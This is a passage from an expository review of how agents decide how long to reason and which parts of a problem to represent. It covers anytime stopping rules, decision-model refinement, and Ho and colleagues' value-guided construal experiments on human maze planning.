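A driver who leaves at once has stopped too soon, because B was on the map and a little more search would have saved 4 minutes. A driver who takes A loses 11 minutes compared with B because the model is wrong, not because the search stopped too soon. Searching this map further would not lead back to B, since every correct calculation puts A at 10 minutes. A better stopping rule can even delay the driver. If finding A takes less than 4 minutes, the rule should continue past B, and the driver arrives later than someone who stopped searching early.

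Ho and colleagues also distinguish computing a plan from using it. In their example, someone plans to pull a coffee table across a living room without considering the couch. The plan would work if the couch weren't there, but the person stumbles over it while carrying out the plan. They therefore judge a simplified representation by how well the plan it produces works in the real task.

Records of actual results can help separate the two kinds of error. If journeys take less time when the driver searches for longer, the driver has been stopping the search too soon. If the predicted times fall but the actual times don't, the map is probably at fault. A controller that has only predicted times can't make this comparison.

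An unknown obstacle does much less damage if the model allows for one. Budd and colleagues tested this on a simulated race track with two finish lines, where an obstacle may block the nearer one. The model has a variable for the obstacle with three values: present, absent and unknown. The best approach is to make a simple plan for reaching the obstacle, then plan the harder route to the other finish line only if the way is blocked. Their learned controller and the one by Lin and colleagues both spent significantly more time planning when the obstacle was there. The learned controller did better. The excess cost over the theoretical minimum was 37% higher for Lin and colleagues' controller. Without the variable, neither could have planned for the obstacle.

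Including every possible fact can make a model too large to solve in the time available. Suppose a driver's route planner tracks twenty yes-or-no features, which give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. If only three of the features affect the choice of route, 8 states would be enough. If a good plan takes 100 passes through the states, a planner that updates a million states per second needs 105 seconds with the large model and less than a thousandth of a second with the small one. A stopping rule might correctly end the large calculation after 20 seconds to limit the delay, and the driver would leave with a poor plan even though the planner could have solved the small model almost immediately.

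Wellman and Liu (2013), in *State-Space Abstraction for Anytime Evaluation of Probabilistic Networks*, written in 1994, measured how quickly this kind of detail adds up. They built a small belief network for a commuter, with variables for the times of departure and arrival, the length of each journey and the hours worked. Each variable covered a range, which they divided into equal intervals. Evaluating one choice of departure time took:

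| Intervals per variable | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of computing | 1.23 | 47 | 484 | 2,600 |

A commuter who needed an answer within a minute could have used at most four intervals on that computer. A modern machine would be far faster, but the steep growth in running time would still be a problem for larger networks.

If the roadblock is one of the driver's twenty features, the driver can safely leave out seventeen only if the roadblock is among the three that remain. A stopping rule does not help the driver choose those three.

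### Refining the description during a run

Some anytime algorithms change their description of the problem as they run. Wellman and Liu's method starts with a coarse version of a belief network, in which each variable's states are merged into two. It calculates the probabilities, splits the most probable merged state of each variable in two, and calculates again. It continues until time runs out or it has restored every state of the original network. If interrupted, it returns the results from the last version it completed.

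The method has to approximate what happens within a merged state. Suppose the chance of arriving late is 0.2 in light traffic and 0.6 in moderate traffic. If the method merges the two, it uses the plain average, 0.4. If light traffic is three times as common, the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Finding the right weights would require evaluating the full network first, which the method is meant to avoid.

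Wellman and Liu tested the method on a model of traffic along a road, with 20 variables of 24 states each. Full evaluation took about 125 seconds, enough time for about ten rounds of refinement. By then the approximation scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it had produced useful estimates much earlier. The results improved quickly at first and then more slowly, the pattern stopping rules handle best.

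This shows that an anytime method can change its description of the problem as it runs. But refinement can find only what the original network contains, and Wellman and Liu also scored their results against that network. If it has no variable for roadblocks, splitting states will never produce one. The order of refinement also favours probable states, which can lead to poor decisions because a rare but very long delay might stay merged with ordinary ones until late in the run. Wellman and Liu add that the error from merging states is hard to bound and can be almost arbitrarily large in the worst case.

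They also propose adding roads to a model gradually, though they did not test this. A driver crossing Ann Arbor doesn't need a road map of the whole United States, while one going from Ann Arbor to Seattle needs the main highways at first, and perhaps the local streets near Omaha when stopping for lunch. A program could start with a rough estimate for the entire journey, then split the journey at an important junction and estimate each part. This would change which variables the model contains, not just how finely it divides them. The program would still take the new roads from a map it already had.

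Ordinary anytime control also allows an answer to become more detailed. One of Zilberstein's measures of quality for anytime algorithms is "specificity", the level of detail in an answer. But specificity doesn't measure whether the details are the right ones. A turn-by-turn plan for route A is more specific than the advice to take route B, even though route A leads to the roadblock.

Controllers have also decided how long to spend changing the form of a problem. In Breese and Horvitz's experiment, the program regrouped the variables of a belief network to make the later calculation faster. With a deadline, the program should regroup for the length of time that gives the calculation the highest chance of finishing in the time left. Suppose the deadline is 10 seconds away, and the calculation has a 60% chance of finishing on time after 1 second of regrouping, an 80% chance after 4 seconds,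 and a 50% chance after 7. The program should regroup for 4 seconds. Preparation and solution can therefore share one time budget, but every grouping describes the same variables and gives the same probabilities, so regrouping can't add a fact that the network is missing.

### Changing the description as a computation

A more general objection is that changing the description of a problem could count as one more computation in a meta-level decision process, judged like any other by its value and the resources it uses. Laskey and Lehner (1994) take this view in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*. They call a model that considers only a restricted set of propositions a "small world", and they treat building and revising such models as a meta-level decision problem.

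Hansen and Zilberstein note that a monitoring controller could base its predictions on the entire state of the computation, which could include the representation in use. They use solution quality alone because they believe it is usually sufficient.

*Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013, written around 1993) works out the idea in the most detail. In its example, a host must decide whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors. The host can refine the model by estimating the probabilities or utilities more carefully, dividing "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle", adding the porch as a third option, or adding a variable that affects the forecast, such as wind speed.

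In their example, an outdoor party is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and an indoor party is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. With a 40% chance of rain, outdoors is worth 0.60 on average and indoors 0.61, so the host should choose indoors. Suppose more thought could move the host's estimate of the chance of rain to anywhere between 30% and 50%, with every value equally likely. The host would switch to outdoors if the estimate fell below about 39%. Being able to switch raises expected utility by about 0.02, so the extra thought is worthwhile if the thinking itself lowers utility by less than that.

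The same calculation applies to changes in what the model describes. To divide rain into downpour and drizzle, the host has to work out how good each location would be in each kind of weather. Poh and Horvitz give ranges for what those values might turn out to be, and on these ranges the division adds less than 0.001 to expected utility. (They print a gain of 0.30, which must be an error, because neither location could be worth more than 0.63 in the refined model.)

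Poh and Horvitz's controller estimates the expected gain from refining the model, then subtracts the effort of making the refinement and the extra computation needed to solve the larger model. It applies the myopic rule to the possible refinements, and Poh and Horvitz suggest looking two refinements ahead when no single one seems worthwhile. Finding the best sequence would mean searching all the combinations, because each refinement changes the value of later ones.

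The driver could use this method to decide whether to check for roadblocks. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that A is blocked, which would make it take 25 minutes. A's expected time is then 10.75 minutes, so it still looks better than B. Checking would save 11 minutes in one case out of twenty, or 33 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. As with the new tunnel, the calculated value of checking is zero if the driver has never thought of a roadblock.

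A driver can estimate the value of looking for missing information without knowing what is missing. Suppose that on 100 earlier trips, checking a live traffic service led to a better route 8 times and saved 9 minutes each time. Another check is then worth about 43 seconds of travel time on average, even if it turns up something the driver has never heard of. Poh and Horvitz propose collecting statistics like these in systems that build their own models. These statistics only help the driver decide whether to check. The traffic service still has to supply the missing fact, and the average may be misleading in an unfamiliar city.

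The method therefore depends on good estimates of what each refinement would produce. Poh and Horvitz suspected that expert analysts have reliable intuitions about this, but had not yet tested this in real decisions. Wellman and Liu thought that weighing a model's accuracy against its computation time was ideal in principle, but pointed out that in practice someone has to specify how each modelling choice affects computation time, and that the meta-level calculation also takes time. Other systems avoid some of this work by choosing from a prepared set of models. In *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (2013), for example, the controller selects both a computing time and the best model it can solve in that time.

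The theory of anytime control, then, does not require a fixed representation of the problem. Researchers who study stopping rules have mostly left the representation to the designer, and some of them, including Horvitz, have studied separately how to improve it. A controller can change the representation if there is a way to propose better ones and estimate their value.

### Computing before the question is complete

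Sometimes a problem arrives in pieces, so nobody can describe it fully at the start. A voice assistant, for example, receives a request word by word and could begin work before the speaker finishes. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a position paper from the company Trooly.AI, examines how to allocate computation "while the specification itself evolves". Waiting brings better information but leaves less time to use it.

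Zhang gives the example of a reader who has to answer a question about a sports report, such as how many points Dallas scored in the first quarter. A reader who knows the question beforehand can keep a running tally of those points and ignore everything else. If the question comes only at the end, the reader can prepare a general index of the events, guess the question, or wait. The tally and the index represent the same report differently, and this reader has to choose between them before knowing the problem.

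Zhang attaches invented numbers to the example to illustrate the trade-off. The report arrives in four blocks, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and ends at 4 seconds. The answer is due at 4.5 seconds. Tallying takes 0.25 seconds per block, indexing takes 0.75, and giving the answer takes 0.25. A reader who guesses the question spends 0.25 seconds on the guess and another 0.25 checking it against the real question, and has to tally again if the guess was wrong. The results are:

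| Method | When the question arrives | Answer delivered at | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | At the start | 4.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Tally | At the end | 5.25 s | 1.25 s |
| General index | Either | 4.25 s | 3.25 s |
| Guess, then tally (right guess) | At the end | 4.50 s | 1.75 s |
| Guess, then tally (wrong guess) | At the end | 5.50 s | 2.75 s |

If the question comes at the start, the tally is best because it meets the deadline with the least work. If the question comes at the end, only the index is certain to meet the deadline. Guessing with a 60% chance of being right meets the deadline in 60% of cases and takes 2.15 seconds of work on average, about a third less than the index. If the reader can do at most 2.75 seconds of work, the full index is impossible and guessing becomes the best of the listed methods. Zhang acknowledges that a partial index or a mixture of methods might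 do better.

An ordinary stopping rule could determine when to end any one of these computations, but it would not show that the reader should have been building an index instead of a tally. Even a perfect tally is useless if it counts the wrong thing for the question that is eventually asked. Zhang cites earlier research on "continual computation", which examined how to use spare time on problems that might come up later and on subtasks that several of those problems share.

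New information can also invalidate work a system has already done. Zhang describes an AI interviewer talking to someone who uses a chatbot for customer reports. While the person is speaking, the interviewer guesses that organising the data takes most of the time and prepares questions about it. The person then explains that the data is already organised and the chatbot only adjusts the tone. The interviewer should discard the guess but keep the confirmed fact that the person uses the chatbot for customer reports.

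The system can easily discard the guess if it has recorded which conclusions depend on it. This is harder if the system has written a summary that mixes the guess with confirmed facts, because deleting the original note does not remove the guess's influence on the summary. The system may then have to rebuild the summary from the evidence that is still valid. A controller deciding whether to start early should therefore consider how much work repairs are likely to take, as well as the time saved. Zhang proposes experiments to compare local repairs, complete rebuilding and waiting for the whole input, but reports no measurements, so how often the time saved by starting early outweighs the repair work remains an open question.

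## Choosing which parts of a problem to represent

To choose between representations, an agent needs a way to score them. Ho and colleagues provide one in their theory of value-guided construal, which they developed to explain how people plan. Under this theory, a good construal contains few details but still leads to a plan that works in the real task.

The theory starts with a list of cause-effect relationships. Each one describes how a single feature of the task affects what happens next, as when a wall stops anyone who walks into it. A construal, written c, is a subset of this list. Each relationship gives every possible next state a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the scores from the relationships it has chosen, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

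P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ the product of φ_i(s′ | s, a) over all relationships φ_i in c

Suppose someone presses the right arrow key to move a dot through a maze. The basic rule of movement gives a score of 0.99999 to moving one square right and 0.00001 to staying put. If an obstacle is on that square, its relationship gives 0 to moving and 1 to staying. Multiplying the scores gives 0 for moving and 0.00001 for staying, so after rescaling, the dot is certain to stay. An agent that leaves the obstacle out of its construal will expect the dot to move.

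The agent then finds the best plan for the simplified task, written π_c. The utility of this plan, U(π_c), is the result of following it in the real task, including everything the construal left out. The value of representation is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where |c| is the number of relationships in the construal. Finding the best construal involves two loops. The inner loop takes one construal and calculates the best plan for it. The outer loop compares construals, running the inner loop for each, and selects the one with the highest value. With seven obstacles to include or leave out, there are 2⁷, or 128, construals to compare.

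### A maze with three obstacles

In an example maze, three corridors lead from the start to the goal. The short corridor takes 6 moves, the middle one 8 and the long one 12. Obstacle A blocks the short corridor and obstacle B blocks the middle one. Obstacle C is in a dead end beside the long corridor, so it blocks no route to the goal.

As in Ho and colleagues' mazes, each move subtracts 1 point. The agent doesn't revise its plan if it runs into an obstacle it has left out, so it pushes against the obstacle forever. A discount of 1% per move limits the total loss to 100 points. Ignoring the small effect of this discount on successful routes, the main results are:

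| Obstacles in the construal | Planned route | What happens in the real maze | U(π_c) | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short corridor | Stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | Middle corridor | Stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| B | Short corridor | Stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| A and B | Long corridor | Reaches the goal | −12 | −14 |
| A, B and C | Long corridor | Reaches the goal | −12 | −15 |

The other three construals include C but omit A or B, so they also leave the agent stuck. The best construal includes A and B and omits C, even though C is the obstacle closest to the agent's route.

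With an empty construal, the agent expects to reach the goal in 6 moves, the best prediction in the table. A controller that judged construals by their predicted results would therefore choose the worst plan. Adding only A or only B to the empty construal also lowers its value, because the agent needs both. An agent that considered adding only one obstacle at a time would add nothing, just as the myopic rule can miss a computation that helps only in combination with another.

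Ho and colleagues suggest a simple test for whether an obstacle matters, which is whether removing it would change the best route. Removing A would open the short corridor and removing B would open the middle one, but removing C would change nothing. The test can fail if two obstacles block the same corridor. Removing only one would leave the corridor closed, so neither would seem to matter, but an agent that left both out of its construal would get stuck. Calculating the value of every construal avoids this error.

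In this maze, subtracting any amount between 0 and about 44 points per obstacle would give the same best construal. Leaving out obstacles can only make a route look shorter, so if the agent can follow its planned route in the real maze, no real route is shorter. If it can't follow the route, it gets stuck. The subtraction mainly excludes obstacles that make no difference.

Complexity and utility conflict more when several moves look equally good. Ho and colleagues' agent chooses between such moves at random. If an obstacle it has left out blocks one of two such moves, the agent wastes one move on average before it picks the open one. If it reaches the square where it faces this choice in only half its runs, leaving out the obstacle loses half a point on average, less than the one point subtracted for including it.

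### How the objective differs from a stopping rule's

Both methods weigh the result of reasoning against a cost, but they choose different things:

| | Stopping rule | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | How long to reason | Which cause-effect relationships to include |
| What it subtracts | The cost of the time spent | The number of relationships included |
| What stays fixed | The description of the problem and usually the algorithm | The list of available relationships, the states, the actions and the rewards |
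| How it scores the answer | Usually within the description | By following the plan in the real task |

The value of representation doesn't measure computing time. Every construal has the same states and actions, so a planner that updates every square of a maze takes about as long with two obstacles as with seven. The route planner in the previous section, by contrast, became much faster when it tracked fewer features. According to Ho and colleagues, the number of relationships reflects how long a description of the task would be. They chose this measure to avoid assuming a particular planning algorithm, and note that a more detailed version could use the amount of computation a specific algorithm needs.

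The formula also assumes that the agent plans perfectly within each construal. An agent with little time would have to choose both what to include in the construal and how long to plan with it. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare construals.

Scoring a plan in the real task requires knowing that task. The driver whose map omits a roadblock can't calculate that the map is a poor construal, but someone who knows about the roadblock can. The formula is therefore useful for judging a representation from outside, and Ho and colleagues use it this way, as a standard to compare people against.

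### Testing the theory on people

Ho and colleagues convert the values into probabilities to make predictions about people. The probability of choosing a construal is proportional to exp(VOR(c)/0.1), so a construal with a value one point higher is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that include it. In the three-corridor maze, this is close to 1 for A and B and close to 0 for C.

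In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had the same cross-shaped wall in the centre and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After reaching the goal, participants saw each obstacle highlighted in turn and rated how aware of it they had been on an eight-point scale, later converted to run from 0 to 1.

Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles by whether their predicted probability was above 0.5, then again by whether average awareness was above 0.5. The association between the two divisions had an effect size, w, of 0.52, where 0 means no association, 1 means a perfect one, and 0.5 is large by convention. In individual ratings, awareness rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in predicted probability. The standard error was 0.003, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the effect on any one rating was modest.

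These participants could look at the obstacles while moving, so their ratings might reflect what they saw along the way. In another experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first move, and the corresponding rise in awareness was 0.115. It was 0.106 in trials that ended after two moves, when participants had planned a route but hardly begun to follow it.

The researchers then designed four "critical" mazes, in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. In his talk *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho gives the example of a truck blocking a distant bridge. A traveller who knows about the truck takes another road and never goes near the bridge, but the truck still determines the route. Obstacles A and B affect the route in the same way in the three-corridor maze.

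After each critical maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to choose the one that had been in the maze. This test doesn't depend on people's ability to report their own awareness. When the predicted probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct choice were about 1.9 times as high. Participants were also more confident about obstacles that, according to the theory, they would include.

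People might remember some obstacles better because of where they are or because they had to steer around them. Two control experiments tested this by giving new participants the same memory questions without any need to plan:

- In the perception control, 88 people saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had studied them, while watching for a red dot.
- In the execution control, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the exact paths that the original participants had taken.

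Ho and colleagues then used the average answers from both controls to help predict the original participants' answers. The theory still improved the predictions, though by an amount that varied across measures. The table shows its coefficients, which measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the predicted probability. The accuracy coefficients are on a log-odds scale and the others are on the 0-to-1 rating scale, so coefficients can be compared only within a row.

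| Measure in the critical mazes | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | 0.648 | 0.58 |
| Confidence | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Awareness, rated by a separate group | 0.175 | 0.054 |

The effect on recall barely changed, while the effects on confidence and awareness fell by more than 60%. Much of the pattern in people's ratings therefore overlaps with what they would notice without planning. The recall results are better evidence that planning itself affects which obstacles people represent.

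Another version recorded attention before participants moved. Each obstacle was visible only while the participant held the mouse pointer over it. With the original mazes (167 people), a one-standard-deviation rise in the predicted probability doubled the odds that someone would look at an obstacle, and those who looked did so for about 17% longer. With the critical mazes (179 people), the same rise multiplied the odds by 2.2 and increased the looking time by about 45%.

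Together, these experiments show that people pay more attention to the parts of a maze that matter for planning, even when those parts are far from their route. They don't show how people find out which parts matter. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by planning with every possible construal, but don't suggest that people do the same. In *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?* (2023), Ho writes that the results establish whether people make this trade-off but don't definitively answer how.

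### Changing the construal during a task

The basic theory allows one construal per maze, but an obstacle may matter only at certain points. Ho and colleagues therefore extended the theory to let the agent change its construal before every move. In this version, called construal modification, the agent loses 1 point for each relationship it adds. Keeping a relationship or dropping one has no cost. The value of being in state s with construal c is

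V(s, c) = U(s) + the highest value, over all new constru­als c′, of Σ P(s′ | s, c′) × V(s′, c′) − |c′ − c|, summed over the possible next states s′

where |c′ − c| is the number of relationships in c′ that were not in c. The probability P(s′ | s, c′) comes from following the plan for c′ in the real maze.

In the three-corridor maze, the agent has to remember A until it is four moves into the long corridor. After two moves, it has 10 left. If it forgot A then, going back and taking the short corridor would seem to need only 2 + 6 = 8, so it would turn round. After three moves, both options would seem to need 9, and after four, turning back would look worse. The agent can forget B one move earlier than A, because the middle corridor is longer than the short one.

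The extended theory predicts that an obstacle receives more attention the larger the share of time the agent spends with it in the construal. An obstacle that affects only a few moves should therefore receive less attention than one that affects most of the route, whereas the basic theory would treat them alike.

### Is selective attention a by-product of search?

People might plan by trying out sequences of moves without simplifying the maze first. They would then notice only the obstacles their search ran into. In the three-corridor maze, someone who mentally tried the short corridor, then the middle one and then the long one would discover A and B but probably not C. Value-guided construal predicts the same pattern, so awareness of these obstacles couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

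The explanations make different predictions in other mazes. Search algorithms that begin at the start of the maze tend to hit obstacles near the start or in promising dead ends, whether or not these affect the final route. Value-guided construal predicts that people attend to important obstacles wherever they are. To compare the explanations, Ho and colleagues ran two search algorithms 200 times on each maze and counted how often each search hit each obstacle.

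These counts were two of ten alternative predictors. Two others came from theories about how people represent future locations and divide a route into stages. The remaining six measured distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the goal or the participant's path, and when the participant came closest to it. The researchers put all ten into one statistical model together with construal modification, then removed one predictor at a time to see how much worse the model fitted. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rises when a model loses a useful predictor. Some of the increases were:

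| Measure | Value-guided construal removed | Distance from the route removed | More useful search predictor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1,080 | 30 |
| Correct recall, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | −1 |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | 1 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, original mazes | 292 | 163 | 95 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, critical mazes | 181 | 15 | 13 |

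In the first row, an obstacle's distance from the participant's path mattered more than its usefulness for planning. In the critical mazes, where the most useful obstacles could be far away, usefulness mattered much more. On every measure, removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. The search predictors added most when people had to uncover the obstacles, which makes sense because nobody can tell that a hidden obstacle matters before looking for it.

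The comparison is evidence that the two search algorithms don't fully explain what people attend to, but people might search in some other way that produces a similar pattern of attention. It also doesn't show whether people simplify the maze before or after they form a plan. Ho and colleagues regard search and construal as compatible, since a person could search within a simplified maze.

Later work found that attention also depends on how the obstacles are arranged. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2026) reanalysed the earlier data and ran a new eye-tracking experiment in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*. People were more aware of an obstacle when they were more aware of its nearest neighbours, even after allowing for how useful the obstacle itself was. An irrelevant obstacle can therefore attract attention because it is next to an important one.

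The researchers added this effect to the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares. This "spotlight" version fitted people's awareness better in all three datasets. It didn't help in mazes where most of the important obstacles were on one side of the screen. In those mazes, people's awareness was already closer to the original predictions, and they moved faster and kept closer to the best route.

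These results suggest that attention helps people plan and isn't only a by-product of planning, although mazes with the important obstacles on one side may be easier for other reasons. A reviewer proposed that attention might follow the path as people trace it through the maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that participants often represented obstacles far from their path, which tracing alone can't explain. They accepted that people might trace a path while forming a construal.

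The new analysis also weakens the claim that people simplify optimally. Participants solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness of the obstacles differed more from the theory's predictions. The researchers suggest that the layout of the obstacles may affect both awareness and speed. Nearly everyone solved the mazes well, so the experiments offer little evidence about how much a better construal improves performance.

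### When people keep an old simplification

A construal that worked well on earlier problems can make a new one harder. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho describes an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker. Participants received a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and had to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container. They do think about the problem and try other ideas, such as melting the candle onto the wall, but spending more time on the same representation may not help them.

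In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) studied this rigidity with mazes made of notched blocks. People could represent each block as a solid obstacle or also pay attention to its notches. In one experiment, 377 participants solved 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes in which the notches offered shortcuts. For some participants, the notches had been useless during training.

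These participants tended to keep ignoring the notches in the test mazes. In the results from Ho's talk, the training condition had a coefficient of −1.90 (standard error 0.17). On the usual log-odds scale, this means that the odds of using the notches were about 85% lower. The odds rose by roughly 12% with each further test maze, so people adapted slowly.

The model that best explained this behaviour penalised the mental effort of representing more detail and of switching to a different kind of construal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut gains 3 points per maze, attending to the notches loses 1 point per maze, and switching loses 6 points once. Switching then gains 2 points per maze, so it is worthwhile only if at least four more mazes have useful notches. A person who expects fewer has good reason to keep ignoring the notches, even though an observer can see the shortcut.

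A switching cost thus makes the best construal depend on earlier tasks, which the original formula leaves out. It can explain why some people seem flexible in one situation and stuck in another. The costs of representing detail also predicted how long participants took to respond.

### Inferring what someone paid attention to

If attention affects behaviour predictably, an observer may be able to infer what people attend to from their behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They are interested in automated systems that interact with people, such as one that has to estimate whether a driver tends to overlook ice.

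In their version of the theory, a construal is a set of objects, and habits can influence which objects a person includes. A driver from a warm region might ignore ice, for example, while one from North Dakota might look for it. The probability of choosing a construal C in situation s is

π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C))

where H_λ adds or subtracts a certain amount for each object of a given kind. A negative amount for ice makes the driver less likely to consider it. The method looks for the amounts, written λ, that make the observed behaviour most probable, averaging over all the construals the driver might have had.

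Suppose a driver who notices an ice patch has a 10% chance of driving over it, and one who ignores it has a 90% chance. A careful driver ignores ice on 30% of trips and a careless one on 80%. The chance of driving over the patch is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% for the careful driver and 74% for the careless one. Seeing a driver cross the ice once multiplies the odds that the driver is careless by only about 2.2. If the driver forms a new construal on each trip, four crossings in four trips multiply those odds by about 22.

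Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. It inferred the drivers' biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car subtracted 100 points and ended the trip, so most drivers took parked cars into account even if they had a fairly strong tendency to ignore them. Drivers with different biases about parked cars therefore behaved alike, which made those biases hard to infer.

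They also compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that infers what people want from what they do. That method usually assumes that people know everything relevant about their situation, so it may infer that a driver who crosses ice likes ice. In one test, a simulated driver with a tendency to ignore ice crossed two patches about equally often. The best reward the standard method could find produced a driver that mostly avoided one patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Treating a gap in someone's representation as a preference can lead to wrong predictions.

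The researchers then used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. Planning separately for every construal would have taken too much computation, so they used a driving program already trained in the simulator and hid vehicles from it to imitate an inattentive driver. Each construal contained a single vehicle. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each.

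The scenes came from real traffic, but the drivers whose attention the method inferred were all simulated and chose their construals in the way the method assumes. Real drivers may choose differently. They also change what they attend to when a new hazard appears, whereas each simulated driver kept one construal throughout a trip. The researchers supplied the rewards and the list of possible biases in advance. Applying the method to people would require inferring their goals and attention together, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same behaviour.

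## Finding a good representation without solving the full problem

Value-guided construal defines the best simplification of a task, but an agent that wants to save computation can't simply apply the definition. The difficulty follows from three premises:

- A construal is only as good as the result of its plan in the real task.
- To calculate that result exactly, the agent has to follow the plan through a model that includes every obstacle.
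- To find the best construal, the agent has to compare these results across construals. With seven obstacles there are 128, and each needs its own plan.

One of the 128 construals includes all seven obstacles, and its plan is the best one for the real maze. So an agent that works through every construal solves the full problem anyway, along with 127 others. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) calls this conclusion paradoxical and cites a 1991 article by Russell and Wefald for it.

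The list of possible construals also grows very quickly with the number of objects. Twenty obstacles give more than a million construals, and a robot task with 360 objects gives more than 10¹⁰⁸. Even with seven obstacles, Ho and colleagues considered only construals of three obstacles to speed up the calculation when they fitted the version of their theory in which the construal can change before every move.

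The argument rules out only an exact search through all construals. Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding the best one. To check a 12-move route through a maze, an agent only has to look at 12 squares. Leaving out obstacles can't make the shortest route longer, so the first plan from a simplified maze that passes the check is also the best plan for the real maze.

In the three-corridor maze, an agent could start with an empty construal, plan to take the short corridor, and discover A when it checks the route. It would then add A to the construal, plan to take the middle corridor, and discover B. With both included, it would choose the long corridor, which is open. It would make three plans instead of eight and never consider C. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) describes an established planning method of this kind, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement,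 which solves a simplified problem, checks the solution on the original, and refines the simplification if the check fails.

This shortcut depends on the type of detail left out. Leaving out an obstacle makes a task look easier, but leaving out a key or a bridge makes it look harder. A plan that works without the bridge may be much worse than one that uses it, and checking the plan won't reveal this.

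### Keeping the choice cheap

Choosing a representation is meta-level reasoning, so the agent has to limit the effort it spends on this choice too. Designers usually prepare a rule beforehand, have the agent look only one step ahead, or let it learn from experience.

Preparing the rule beforehand works well for deciding when to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein's controller looks up its decisions in a table the designer has already calculated. A designer could also store a good construal for each common task. A commuter who drives the same route every day could reasonably spend an hour working out which junctions matter, because the result will be useful for years. But Ho and colleagues' participants faced a new maze on every trial, so a stored construal would have been of little use to them.

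An agent that looks one step ahead starts with seven comparisons instead of 128, but it fails in the three-corridor maze, where A and B are useful only together. Looking two obstacles ahead would work there, but it would fail in a maze with three blocked corridors.

An agent that learns from experience estimates which details are likely to matter instead of calculating their value. Chen and colleagues object that such estimates don't easily carry over to new tasks. They also criticise searching for the best plan within a time budget, because the agent may spend much of that time on construals it then discards. The first objection is weaker when the new task resembles earlier ones. Some of the machine planners described below learned from small problems and then did well on much larger ones of the same type.

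### Adding details just in time

Chen and colleagues propose that people don't choose a construal before they plan. In their Just-in-Time model, the construal grows during a single mental simulation. At the start it contains only the object that moves, the goal and anything common to every scene. The model then repeats four steps:

1. It simulates the next movement using only the objects in the construal.
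2. It looks at the actual scene close to the simulated position, to see whether anything is in the way.
3. It adds any object it finds there to the construal.
4. It may forget objects that it added earlier. The longer an object has gone unused, the more likely the model is to forget it.

For mazes, the model plans a route with a randomised version of A* and simulates following it, checking one square ahead. If an obstacle covers the next square, the model adds it and plans a new route from its current position. In the three-corridor maze, it would typically discover A, then B, then take the long corridor. The model never has to score a construal, so the paradox doesn't arise. The scene holds all the details, but the model checks only the few squares along its simulated route.

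The Just-in-Time model's construals sometimes differ from value-guided ones. Suppose two routes look equally short but an obstacle blocks one of them. Value-guided construal always includes the obstacle, since an agent that ignored it might choose the blocked route. The Just-in-Time model includes it only if the simulation happens to start along that route. The Just-in-Time model also includes objects that the simulation runs into but that don't affect the final result, which value-guided construal leaves out.

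### Mazes and falling balls

Chen and colleagues compared both models with the data from Ho and colleagues' maze experiments, using the version of value-guided construal that had fitted best. They then ran two experiments with falling balls. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's responses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship, and a negative value means people tended to do the opposite of what the model predicted.

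| Measure | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering hidden obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering hidden obstacles, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall of objects, falling balls | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Confidence, falling balls | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Recall of objects, follow-up with falling balls | 0.84 | −0.65 |

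The maze recall data barely distinguish the models, whose predictions correlated at 0.95. The difference was much larger when people had to uncover the obstacles with the mouse. But this task favours a model of gradual discovery, because nobody can choose a construal in advance from obstacles they haven't seen. The result is good evidence about how people search for information, but weaker evidence about how they simplify a scene they can see in full.

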